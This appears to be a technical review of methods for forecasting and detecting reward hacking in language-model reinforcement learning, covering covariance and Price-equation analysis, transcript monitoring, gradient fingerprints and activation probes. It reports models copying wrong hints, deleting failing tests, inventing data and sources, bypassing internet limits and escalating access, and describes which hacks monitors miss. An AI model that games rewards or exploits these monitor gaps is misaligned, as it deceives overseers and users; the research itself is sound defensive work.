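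The reward rises by the step size times 0.41 (0.30 + 0.5 × 0.22). Formatting accounts for 0.11 of the 0.41, or 27%. Formatting's share of the advantage as a reward term is also 27%, and by the covariance rule, this share is the fraction of the next gain in reward that will come from more formatting.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of correctness with reward | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Covariance of formatting with reward | 0.22 | 0.105 |
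| From the bonus | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| From its correlation with correctness | 0.10 | 0 |
| Formatting's share of the reward gain | 27% | 37% |

At the later stage, the policy is correct 90% of the time, and formatting is no longer correlated with correctness. Formatting now rises slightly faster than correctness, and its share of the reward gain has grown to 37%. The reward function has not changed, but the policy now has little correctness left to gain, while 30% of its responses are still unformatted. A team that computed the share only at the start would underestimate how much of the later gain came from formatting.

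### The Price equation

The exact result, $\Delta F = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, f)$, is a special case of an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models. Price's version also allows for the possibility that the measurement changes during the update. If response $y$ has score $s$ before the update and $s + \Delta s$ after it, the average score $T$ changes by

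$$\Delta T = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

In biology, $\omega$ is an animal's number of offspring relative to the average, and $\Delta s$ is how much its offspring differ from the animal itself. In training, selection is the change that comes from some responses becoming more common and others rarer, and transmission is the change in the score of a given response.

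Transmission is zero whenever the score depends only on the prompt and the text of the response. For example, the number of headers in a given answer is the same whichever checkpoint produced it. The term matters when the score depends on the model's internal activity, because the same text can produce different activity after an update. It would also matter if a team replaced the judge that measures sycophancy halfway through a run, because the average score could then jump without any change in the policy.

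Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity and makes no predictions. The factors $\omega$ can be measured only after the update, by sampling responses from the old checkpoint and computing the probability of the same text under the new one. For a feature of the text, the change calculated from the equation must equal the difference between counts taken before and after the update, apart from sampling error. Close agreement is therefore a check on the sampling and not evidence for a theory of training.

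The exact equation is still useful for comparison with the reward-based approximation. If headers have become 5 points more common and their covariance with the reward accounts for 2 of those points, the other 3 came from other causes, perhaps the KL penalty or what the policy learned on other prompts. The goblin metaphors are an extreme case. In conversations without the Nerdy personality, their covariance with the Nerdy reward would have been zero, but the exact equation would still have counted their increase.

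Measuring $\omega$ works only for checkpoints that are close together. When the policies differ too much, a few responses get very large factors and dominate the average. In one experiment by Soubki and colleagues, 512 responses were equivalent to between 369 and 485 equally weighted ones when the checkpoints were a single step apart. In another, which trained more of the network, 512 responses were equivalent to only 6 to 12 across the first three steps.

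Gardner also writes the selection term as the slope of $\omega$ against the feature times the feature's variance. Selection therefore stops changing a feature if it is no longer associated with higher reward, or if all responses have the same amount of it. In particular, selection can't act on a behaviour that the policy never produces.

### Trait hitchhiking

In the early stage of the worked example, nearly half of the increase in formatting was unrelated to the bonus. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking", in which a trait that the reward function doesn't target becomes more or less common because it tends to occur in responses that training favors or disfavors. They compare it to the Soviet experiment in which geneticists bred foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

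The first experiment used a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and some actions had a trait that didn't affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when high-quality actions had it more often, and rarer when low-quality actions did.

In their language-model experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on four-option arithmetic questions. In five conditions, each question came with a hint such as "My guess is B," which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no hints. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. There were three runs per condition, 18 in total. Each run had 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight responses per question.

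The policy answered 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. The measure of sycophancy is how much more often the policy chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer than when the hint suggested the other one. It is 0 if hints make no difference and 1 if the policy always copies them.

The covariance rule gives a rough expectation for each condition. A policy that guesses at random picks the suggested option a quarter of the time, and we can calculate the covariance between copying the hint and earning the reward for such a policy.

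| Hints correct in training | Covariance of copying with reward, for a guessing policy | Wrong hints at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.04 | Almost no effect |
| 25% | 0 | Almost no effect |
| 50% | 0.06 | Followed almost always |
| 75% | 0.13 | Followed almost always |
| 90% | 0.16 | Followed almost always |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time contains no information, and the covariance changes sign at that accuracy. The results fit this well, except that the 10% hints created an incentive to avoid the suggested option, which the policy doesn't seem to have learned to do. The running total of exact covariances ended within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, as it should.

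Whether copying a hint counts as a hitchhiker is debatable. Floppy ears did not make the foxes tamer, but copying a hint that is right half the time does earn more reward for a model that can't do the arithmetic. Hints are not part of the reward function, so copying meets the definition, but it would be equally fair to call it a rewarded shortcut. The simulation is a clearer demonstration of a hitchhiker. The experiment's most useful result may be that a correct reward function did not prevent the problem. The checker never made a mistake, yet the policy learned to follow wrong suggestions because following suggestions earned more reward on the training prompts.

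Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, though they didn't test this. The right size is easy to get wrong because, in the worked example, it changes during training. Early on, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the formatting bonus, but formatting would still increase because of its link to correctness. A penalty of about 0.92 would be needed to keep it steady. At the later stage, 0.5 would be enough, and 0.92 would reduce formatting.

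### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

Developers often respond to an exploit by changing the reward model, and the covariance rule can help them predict what the policy will do next. Let $\Delta r$ be the new model's score for a response minus the old model's. Compared with a run that keeps the old reward model, the average of feature $f$ should differ by about

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big]$$

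where $\mathrm{Cov}_x$ is the covariance within prompt $x$ and $\kappa$ is roughly the step size times the number of steps. Everything except $\kappa$ is available before the new run starts.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with the eight altered reward models described earlier, plus a placebo retrained to reproduce the original scores. They took six policies already trained for 600 steps, gave each a short warm-up on the placebo, and sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. They recorded all their forecasts, then trained each policy for 200 steps against each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs in total. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

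They compared the covariance forecast with one based on deletion effects, the average drops in score when a feature is deleted. The second forecast multiplies the change in each feature's deletion effect by that feature's covariance with the feature of interest. Under two of the altered reward models, responses grew until 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit, so the researchers excluded those runs under a rule set in advance. The table shows how much of the change in the remaining runs each forecast explained by steps 160 to 200.

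| Feature | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold type | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

The price forecast fails on length, which has no price of its own. When a reward model began to favor headers, it also gave higher scores to the longer responses that tend to contain them. The score difference $\Delta r$ includes that effect, but a list of prices omits it. Under two of the six reward models, the price forecast predicted the wrong direction of change in length. Prices predicted the change in headers better than covariance did, so covariance's overall advantage depends heavily on including length. For 20 changes in the deletable features, the covariance forecast had the same sign from every starting policy, and both methods predicted the direction of all 20 correctly.

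The 82% also somewhat overstates the forecasts' accuracy, since the researchers fitted one value of $\kappa$ per feature after seeing the results. It shows that the forecasts had the right relative sizes. For a stricter test, they made three real upgrades, replacing the reward model with one trained on more data or built from a different model family. With $\kappa$ fixed at its values from the earlier runs, the covariance forecast explained 66% of the change and correctly predicted all seven directions that were consistent across starting policies. In a set of GRPO runs, a version of the forecast that divides by the standard deviation explained 75%, compared with 55% for prices.

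The researchers also varied the weight of the KL penalty in 18 longer runs, after increasing the reward for headers and list markers. Quadrupling the weight hardly affected how fast formatting grew in the first 30 steps (0.150 extra elements per response per step at the lowest weight and 0.137 at the highest), but it roughly halved the level at which growth stopped, from 7.4 extra elements to 3.9. A stronger KL penalty may therefore limit how far an exploit goes, but shouldn't be expected to delay its start.

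### How long a forecast lasts

The feature $f$ can be any number attached to a response, including its rent, which is the gap between its standardized proxy and gold rewards. The covariance of rent with $\Delta r$ then predicts whether a new reward model will reduce rent, so there is no need to guess which features the policy will start to exploit.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used this to rank the six altered reward models and compared the forecast ranking with the observed one. The table gives the rank correlations.

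| Runs | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| Repeated with equal spread of rewards | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Repeated with GRPO | 0.89 | −0.83 |

Each ranking has only six reward models, so one such correlation would be weak evidence, but the same reversal appeared in all three sets of runs. The observed early ranking was itself a poor predictor of the later one. Someone who chose the reward model with the least rent after 30 steps would have chosen the one that had the most rent at the end.

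At steps 20 to 30, rent under the six reward models differed from rent under the placebo by only −0.03 to +0.02 standard deviations. By the end, the differences ranged from almost nothing to +0.23. The forecast predicted the early order correctly, but the early effects were too small to matter much.

The effects of the three real upgrades did not reverse. All three upgrades lowered rent, by 0.07 to 0.10 standard deviations early and by 0.14 to 0.38 at step 200. The forecast ranked them correctly, and although three is few to rank, it also got the direction of each effect right. One possible reason is that the effects were larger. The researchers suggest another, that none of the upgrades reduced the reward for headers. Policies trained with a reward model that did reduce it dropped headers two to three times as much as forecast and moved furthest from where they had started, and the late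 rise in rent roughly followed that distance.

They then tested this explanation by raising and lowering the reward for formatting by equal amounts. The policies again moved further after the reduction, but gold reward did not fall in line with the distance moved, so the cause of the reversal is still uncertain. Recomputing the covariance at step 400 was more informative. After the reduction, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled under a strong KL penalty. Under a weaker penalty it had changed sign, so the reward model with the reduced reward for formatting now encouraged formatting relative to the placebo.

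The worked example has the same property in a milder form. A covariance describes the policy that generated the responses, and training keeps changing that policy. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* calls this the "dynamical insufficiency" of the Price equation, because the covariances may differ in the next generation and can't be calculated from the equation. Monitoring therefore means recomputing the covariances at regular checkpoints, which takes little compute. All the sampling, scoring and reward-model training in the study took under 100 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,950 for the reinforcement learning runs.

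The same covariance also ranked 13 repairs from the earlier rent-seeking experiments, such as audits and length penalties, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 between steps 50 and 150. This is weaker evidence than the forecasts because the researchers already knew how those repairs had turned out. The corresponding correlations for gold reward were only 0.28 to 0.51.

### Following features inside the model

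Headers and hints are easy to count. When no simple rule can detect a behaviour, the activity of a feature inside the policy can serve as the measure instead. A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of these features, and each one's activity on a response can replace $f$ in the covariance rule.

The difficulty is comparing checkpoints. A sparse autoencoder numbers its features arbitrarily, so if researchers train a new one for every checkpoint, feature 4,974 at step 0 has nothing to do with feature 4,974 at step 600. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solve this with a single autoencoder for the whole run:

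1. Collect internal activity from the starting model and from every checkpoint, at the same layer.
2. Train one sparse autoencoder on all of it together, then freeze it.
3. Encode each checkpoint's activity with the frozen autoencoder.
4. Plot each feature's average activity over training.

Including every checkpoint in step 2 means the dictionary can contain features that only appear late in training. However, the autoencoder can't be trained until the run is over. To monitor a run live, a team would have to reuse an autoencoder from a similar earlier run or retrain one from time to time, and retraining changes how the features are numbered.

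One study examined how a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model changed over 600 steps of training on mathematics. The reward required a correct answer inside a special tag or box. Most of the change occurred in about ten features near the model's output. The features that grew responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas, while those that shrank responded to the people, objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the growth occurred in the first 50 steps.

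To see whether these features mattered, the researchers added the growing ones to the starting model's internal activity, with no training at all.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before training, features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

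The margins of error are several points wide, but the pattern is clear enough. The reward had more than tripled, mainly because the policy had learned to put answers where the checker would find them. The policy improved at the task itself later, and after a further 2,000 steps, 40.8% of its answers were correct regardless of format.

There are good reasons not to rely on this method alone. The autoencoder did not reproduce about 52% of the variance in the model's activity, so an exploit could easily lie in the part it misses. When the researchers repeated the training with other algorithms, the changes in the features correlated at only 0.42 on average. The choice of prompts also matters. One heavily trained policy cut its responses to training problems from 205 tokens to 9, giving only the answer and still getting high reward, but it wrote normal solutions to held-out problems. Tracking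 its features on held-out problems would have missed the exploit.

An internal feature's average can also change through transmission. Du and colleagues measured their main drift figures at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins. If the set of prompts is fixed, this measurement can't reflect which responses became more common, so all of the drift is transmission. A measurement has to include the response to show which features the reward is selecting.

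Soubki and colleagues did this with 15 features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model during 20 steps of training on word problems. They chose five features whose activity correlated with correct answers at the start, five whose activity correlated with wrong answers, and five with almost no correlation with either. In their first experiment they trained only the layers above the one they were measuring, so that transmission was zero. Activity generally rose in the first group and fell in the second, as the covariance rule predicts. Most of this change happened by step 5, although accuracy kept improving after that.

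They then trained every layer, and transmission became large for some features. Among the five that went with correct answers it averaged 55% of the size of the observed change, compared with 2% among the five that went with wrong ones. Three averages are enough to separate the two terms:

| Average activity of the feature | Model that processes the text | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Old checkpoint | Old checkpoint |
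| $b$ | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
| $c$ | New checkpoint | New checkpoint |

Selection is $b - a$ and transmission is $c - b$. For one feature over the first three steps, selection was +0.097 and transmission −0.143, so the average fell by 0.046. A chart of that feature would have suggested that training was discouraging it, when in fact the responses that contained more of it were becoming more common. (The split is partly a convention. The version of the equation in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* amounts to running the new checkpoint on the old responses instead, which gives the same total but can divide it differently.)

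*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found little sign, for three concepts, that training rotates a model's internal representations until a fixed feature no longer means the same thing. It compared the direction that represents each concept before and after reinforcement learning on programming problems, and the cosine similarity was at least 0.99, even in a model that had learned to hack its tests. This doesn't make transmission negligible, because the activity along a direction can change while the direction stays the same.

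### What a covariance cannot show about causes

A feature's covariance with the reward predicts whether the feature will spread, but it doesn't show that the reward function rewards the feature itself. Formatting's covariance of 0.22 would be the same if there were no formatting bonus and formatted answers were correct more often. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) makes the general point that splitting a change into such terms is "purely a description of change" until one adds assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

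Regression can separate the direct part if the important features are all in it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the selection term for several features as their covariance matrix times a list of slopes, where each slope is the effect of one feature on the outcome with the others held fixed. For the early stage of the worked example, this is

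$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.30 \\ 0.22 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.10 \\ 0.10 & 0.24 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the slopes are the true values of a correct answer and of formatting. Leave correctness out, and the slope for formatting becomes 0.22/0.24, or 0.92, nearly twice the real bonus. With a learned reward model nobody has the full list of features, so any slope may include the effect of something missing.

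Deletion prices avoid this problem, and the two measurements are more useful together than either is alone.

| | Covariance clearly positive | Covariance near zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Price clearly positive** | The feature is spreading, at least partly because the reward model favors it | An exploit that the policy isn't using, or already uses in every response |
| **Price near zero** | The feature is probably accompanying something else that earns reward | No sign of a problem at present |

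Neither measurement covers what the policy learns on one kind of prompt and carries over to another. The most direct test of a cause is to change the reward and train again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues could attribute the changes they saw to their altered reward models because the placebo runs shared the same starting policies, prompts and random seed. Each of the 54 runs took about 14 GPU-hours for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. A team that suspects a feature can run a smaller test by copying a checkpoint and training both copies for a while, one with the original reward and one without the reward for that feature. In the worked example, formatting would keep rising in both copies, and the difference in speed would be the effect of the bonus.

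## Finding the responses that exploit the reward

A covariance shows that a feature is spreading, but not which responses get reward they don't deserve. One checkpoint can produce thousands of responses, so a team needs a way to choose which ones to read.

### Why averages hide local exploitation

Suppose that between two checkpoints, the proxy reward rises on all 100 evaluation prompts, while the gold reward rises by 0.2 on 90 of them and falls by 1.0 on the other 10. The average gold reward still rises by 0.08 along with the proxy reward, so the run looks healthy even though the policy has learned to exploit the reward on a tenth of the prompts. This will show up in the average only if the exploit spreads or the real gains stop.

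Keeping each prompt's scores separate avoids the problem. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) followed 64 prompts across 30 pairs of neighboring checkpoints, giving 1,920 transitions. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The gold score was a Claude model's 1-to-10 rating of each reply's helpfulness. Abahana counted a transition as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose and the rating fell.

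Under the most aggressive training, which had no KL penalty, 37 of 256 transitions (14.45%) met this definition. In 3 of 12 training settings, individual prompts showed hacking but the checkpoint averages never did. In one of these settings, a run with a KL penalty, 12 of 128 transitions counted as hacking.

The 14.45% is weaker evidence of exploitation than it seems. Here are the aggressive runs' transitions in which both scores changed:

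| | Rating rose | Rating fell |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Proxy reward fell | 30 | 27 |

If the two scores had moved independently, about 34 transitions would have landed in the hacking cell. Abahana's data don't show that particular prompts are prone to exploitation. It reports that 38 of the 64 prompts had repeated hacking transitions and that one prompt had five, but scattering the 127 hacking transitions at random over the prompts would also put two or more on about 38 of them.

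Tracking individual prompts is useful regardless of these results, because averages cancel losses against gains in any run. But anyone who uses the method needs to know how much apparent hacking comes from noise. One way to find out is to sample two sets of responses from the same checkpoint, score both, and count how often the second set seems to hack relative to the first. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces the noise.

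Abahana also trained a logistic regression to predict which transitions would be hacking, using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint. These included both scores, the KL divergence and the response length. The regression had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC) of 0.821. This is the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen hacking transition than to a randomly chosen non-hacking one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

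ROC-AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. When hacks are rare, a model with a good ROC-AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. Of the 576 transitions in the test set, 38 were hacks. The logistic regression caught 30 of them and raised 150 false alarms. A random forest had almost the same ROC-AUC (0.813), but at its threshold it caught 4 hacks and raised 13 false alarms.

Some of the 0.821 probably comes from regression to the mean. A reply with an unusually high rating is likely to get a lower one next time, whatever training does, and the earlier rating was one of the inputs. The training and test sets also contained transitions from the same prompts and runs, so the result can't show that the prediction would work in a new run.

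### Responses outside the reward model's reliable range

Tracking every prompt requires gold scores for every response. Two signals that are easier to obtain can suggest where a reward model is likely to be wrong, and a team can then collect gold scores there.

One sign that a response exploits the reward is disagreement among reward models. A team can train several models, using different samples of the preference data or different base models, and look for responses that they score very differently. The models should mostly agree on familiar kinds of response, but nothing in their training forces them to agree on unfamiliar ones. This method can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, because a shared error doesn't make their scores differ.

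In the rent-seeking experiments, comparing the two reward models' scores might have exposed the Qwen model's bias toward confident specifics or the Llama model's bias toward displays of diligence, but not a bias toward tidy formatting that both had learned from the same preference data. Each audit that targeted disagreement between the scores helped only about as much as a random audit.

Training several reward models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers approximate them with one. Abahana scored each response four times with the same reward model, randomly switching off a tenth of the units in its reward head each time, and used the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty. Subtracting a multiple of that spread from the reward lowered the hacking rate from 14.5% to 11.3% with a small multiple and 10.9% with a larger one, but the confidence intervals include no reduction. A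 spread estimated from four scores has a standard error of about 40%. The scores also come from almost the same network, so this method is even less able to expose systematic errors than separately trained reward models are.

The other signal comes from inside the reward model. InfoRM, a reward model from 2024, uses an information bottleneck, which trains it to compress each response into a compact internal code that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards as much else as possible. According to the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, responses from an over-optimized policy fall outside the compact region established by the reward model's training. InfoRM's developers proposed the Cluster Separation Index to detect these outliers without gold labels. A rise in the index is meant to be an early sign of reward hacking.

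Later methods use more specific signs of exploitation. The survey describes one that trains a second network to recognize exploiting responses, using the reward model's last internal state as input. Another, CausalRM, divides that state into a part that tracks human preferences and a part that holds irrelevant features such as length. A third tracks the total size of the activity in the policy's final layer, which drops sharply when the policy starts to ignore the prompt and write to a template. This measure adds very little computation, because the policy computes the activity anyway.

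An outlier is not necessarily an exploit, because a policy that learned to write better proofs than any in the preference data would also produce outliers. Missing an exploit is just as likely, since a biography with an invented date looks like any other biography and may sit in the middle of the cluster. Disagreement and outliers are reasonable ways to choose which responses to check, but they cannot replace checking. According to the survey, a measure like this becomes less reliable once developers use it as a penalty or a stopping rule.

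### Reading transcripts at scale

All of these signals are numbers, so developers can't tell from them alone what an unforeseen exploit is. People can identify one by reading the responses, but a modern training run produces far more text than people can read, and one episode of an agent using tools may be very long. Developers now use other models for most of the reading.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning. Tools running on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarized the transcripts recursively, splitting long ones into pieces and then summarizing the summaries. They also rated every summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

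| Behavior | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|
| Tried to get around limits on internet access | About 0.05% |
| Succeeded, and downloaded data that shortcut the task | About 0.01% |
| Gained extra access inside the test environment after being blocked | About 0.2% |

The most notable finding was the internet access, a clear case of reward hacking. The reviewers also saw the model delete failing tests instead of fixing the fault, invent missing input data, and cite sources it had not consulted. They saw no clear deception for any purpose other than completing the task.

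Sampling on this scale makes very rare behavior visible. Something that happens in 0.01% of episodes appears about 30 times in 300,000 transcripts, while a person who read 300 transcripts would have a 3% chance of seeing it at all. The review can still miss cases if the summary omits the relevant detail or the rating doesn't detect it, so the true rates could be higher than those in the table.

Anthropic tested for such misses by running its monitoring on a varied set of realistic reward hacks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the monitoring flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough for the company to have treated them as a severe problem. It missed or did not reliably detect the following:

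- The model tried to exploit a tool in an unsupported way, and the monitor put this down to inefficiency.
- The model did only the part of the task that would be graded, or looked for easy points.
- The model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.
- The prompt had described the behavior as permissible, a technique that developers use to stop a hack from generalizing.

The confident wrong answer is the most worrying of these exploits for anyone training against a reward model. The Qwen reward model encouraged it by overrating invented details. A monitor that reads the transcript can't check the truth any better than the grader could, so it may well make the same mistake. Partial work is similarly hard to catch, because the transcript looks normal to a reader who doesn't know what else the task required. Giving the monitor a reference answer, or the full request and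 the grading criteria, would probably help with both.

The 90% is also a share of the kinds of hack tested, not of hacked episodes, and it includes only hacks that people already knew to test. Anthropic found that the monitoring withstood a single attempt to disguise a hacked transcript but not repeated attempts guided by the monitor's feedback. The company considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor.

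Reviewers can also find a behavior in training without knowing what it will lead to. Anthropic's reviewers had seen loosely similar reward hacking before the model was widely used internally, but they were unsure how it would generalize. The most concerning behavior came to light only during that internal use.

### Gradient fingerprints

A reader can't catch an exploit if the response looks honest. Suppose a math problem comes with an identification number that happens to be the answer. A policy may learn to use that number and write a plausible derivation that ends with it, and the checker will accept the answer.

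Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look for a difference in how the policy processes such a response. Their method, GRIFT, uses the gradient: the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to change to make the response more likely. The hypothesis is that copied and worked-out answers call for different changes even when they read alike. For a set of responses from one checkpoint, the method works as follows:

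1. **Choose the layers.** For each layer, compute the average cosine similarity between its output and the output of the layer before. Keep the five layers with the lowest similarity, since these change the representation of the text the most.
2. **Compute the gradients.** Attach small adapters, which are extra sets of adjustable weights, to the attention blocks of those five layers. Compute the gradient of each response's log-probability with respect to the adapter weights. This requires no training, and the policy stays as it is.
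3. **Compress them.** Multiply each gradient by a fixed random matrix to reduce it to 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
4. **Cluster them.** Divide the fingerprints into two groups with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of two centers and moves the centers until the groups settle.
5. **Label the clusters.** Have an expert read the 16 responses closest to each center. The cluster with more honest responses among its 16 becomes the honest cluster, and the other becomes the hacking cluster.
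6. **Score every response.** Compare its distances to the two centers.

The gradient in step 2 would usually be that of the loss, which points in the opposite direction, but the sign makes no difference as long as it is the same for every response. With $d^+$ the squared distance to the center of the honest cluster and $d^-$ the squared distance to the center of the hacking cluster, the score is

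$$S = \frac{e^{-d^-}}{e^{-d^+} + e^{-d^-}}$$

A response with $d^+ = 1.2$ and $d^- = 0.4$ scores 0.69. Anything above 0.5 is closer to the hacking cluster, so a high score means suspected hacking. (The paper's introduction describes the score the other way round.)

The expert reads only 32 responses per checkpoint, so a person could do the work, but the researchers used GPT-5.3. They compared GRIFT with two other methods. In one, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters (32 billion for programming) judges whether each response is a hack. The other, TRACE, cuts the policy's reasoning short at various points and makes the policy answer immediately. A policy that can answer correctly after a small part of its reasoning probably didn't need the rest.

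The table shows F1 scores, most of which are approximate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it reaches 100% only when both do.

| Task | The exploit | GRIFT | TRACE | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, first 15 steps | Using an answer hidden in the prompt | 67–77% | At most 53% | At most 43% |
| Programming | Using an answer hidden in the prompt | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Multiple-choice logic | Guessing an option | 80% | 60% | 40% |

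For math and programming, the researchers determined which responses were hacks by replacing the hidden answer with a wrong one. If the policy's answer then became wrong too, they counted the original response as a hack. No such test exists for guessing, so for the logic problems they used GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

GRIFT stopped working on the math task at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks and its F1 fell to 16%. Wang, Pham and colleagues explain that K-means tends to form clusters of similar size, so when few responses aren't hacks, it splits the hacks between both clusters. They consider this a minor limitation because hacking is obvious by then, and a team already using GRIFT would have been warned much earlier.

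The 16% also affects how to read the other scores. If 92% of responses are hacks, randomly splitting the responses into two equal groups gives an F1 of about 65% for finding the hacks and 14% for finding the honest responses. The reported 16% is close to the second figure, which suggests that F1 here measures how well a method finds honest responses. If so, the earlier scores are less impressive than they look, because a method that called every response honest would score 67% when half of them are honest and 82% when 70% are. GRIFT still did better than the alternatives on the same responses.

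The comparison with the judge was also not quite fair, because the Qwen2.5 judges were much weaker than the GPT-5.3 model that labeled GRIFT's clusters. A current model reading every response would presumably have done better, but it would still have made mistakes. On the programming task, GPT-5.3 judged 94% to 100% of the responses it read from the honest cluster to be honest, but only 55% to 59% of that cluster passed the test with the wrong hint. GRIFT can still work despite such mistakes because the labels only have to show which cluster is more honest. This also means that the honest cluster may contain responses that aren't honest.

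Wang, Pham and colleagues found more convincing evidence by using each method to filter the responses to the math problems, keeping only responses that seemed honest. Among the responses GRIFT kept, 88% passed the test with the wrong hint, compared with 71% of those TRACE kept.

The method's main drawback is that it is slow. In the paper, it took an average of 2.8 minutes per response, so processing 500 responses one after another would take almost a day. It can also handle only two kinds of behavior at a time. On the logic problems, a third group of fingerprints had appeared by step 25, and F1 fell from 83% to 77%.

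### Probes on the policy's internal activity

A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that takes the policy's internal activity as input and estimates whether a response is a hack. Running a probe takes much less compute than computing a gradient, because the policy already produces this activity while writing the response.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, report some of the best results. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either ordinary instructions or examples of reward hacking. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from activations in the last four layers, then trained a linear classifier on those features to tell the two versions of each model apart. They tested the classifier on models not used to train it, which had been fine-tuned on mixtures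 containing 5% to 90% hacking examples. Its F1 scores, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, were between 0.76 and 0.95.

The probe gives an estimate for every word, so it can flag a response before it is finished. When the models reasoned first, the signal was strongest early for Llama and late for Qwen, so a team would have to learn where to look in each model's responses.

These scores have limited relevance to a training run for two reasons. The classifier learned to tell which model had produced the activity, not which responses were hacks, so it may have learned any difference between the two sets of fine-tuning data. The hacking also came from a dataset of examples, and an exploit that a policy discovers for itself during reinforcement learning might produce quite different activity inside the model.

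*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested probes on exploits of that kind. In one task, Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies for a reward that combined the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the writing. The policy learned to add many false facts. A probe that detected 68% of the hacks in its own training data caught only about 30% of these. The probe's outputs also influenced training, so the drop may partly reflect optimization against the probe, not just unfamiliar responses. In their programming task, Wong and colleagues found that the accuracy of probes and AI judges before training poorly predicted their performance during it. They recommend training probes on responses from the same task where possible.

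Even an accurate probe may be unnecessary if a simpler check works as well. In a small experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was trained on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted one wrong number, which the prompt included as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time. A linear probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint identified every hack, and the size of the answer alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.98. The probe also couldn't usefully predict copying in advance. Before the model had written anything, the probe's ROC-AUC was 0.565, close to guessing.

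The experimenter then tried to produce a better-disguised hack by making the checker require several lines of working. The policy never learned to fake this working and became better at arithmetic instead, so the probe had no hack to detect. This was one run of a very small model, but other reports of a probe's accuracy should also include how well a simple check of the text does on the same responses.

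Wang, Pham and colleagues studied disguised hacks. Their linear probe, trained on the model's hidden activity, scored an F1 of only about 0.5 on the math task at every step. Clustering the same activity without labels scored 0.61 to 0.66 over the first 15 steps, so the activity contained some useful information. These experiments differ in too many ways to support a firm conclusion, but so far probes have done best on hacks that are also visible in the text.

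Probes may be more useful for choosing which transcripts to read than for deciding what is a hack. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features this way for Claude Mythos Preview. It identified features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception, then periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Because this threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, a Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the feature had an innocent explanation, such as a story about deception. People then read the most concerning groups.

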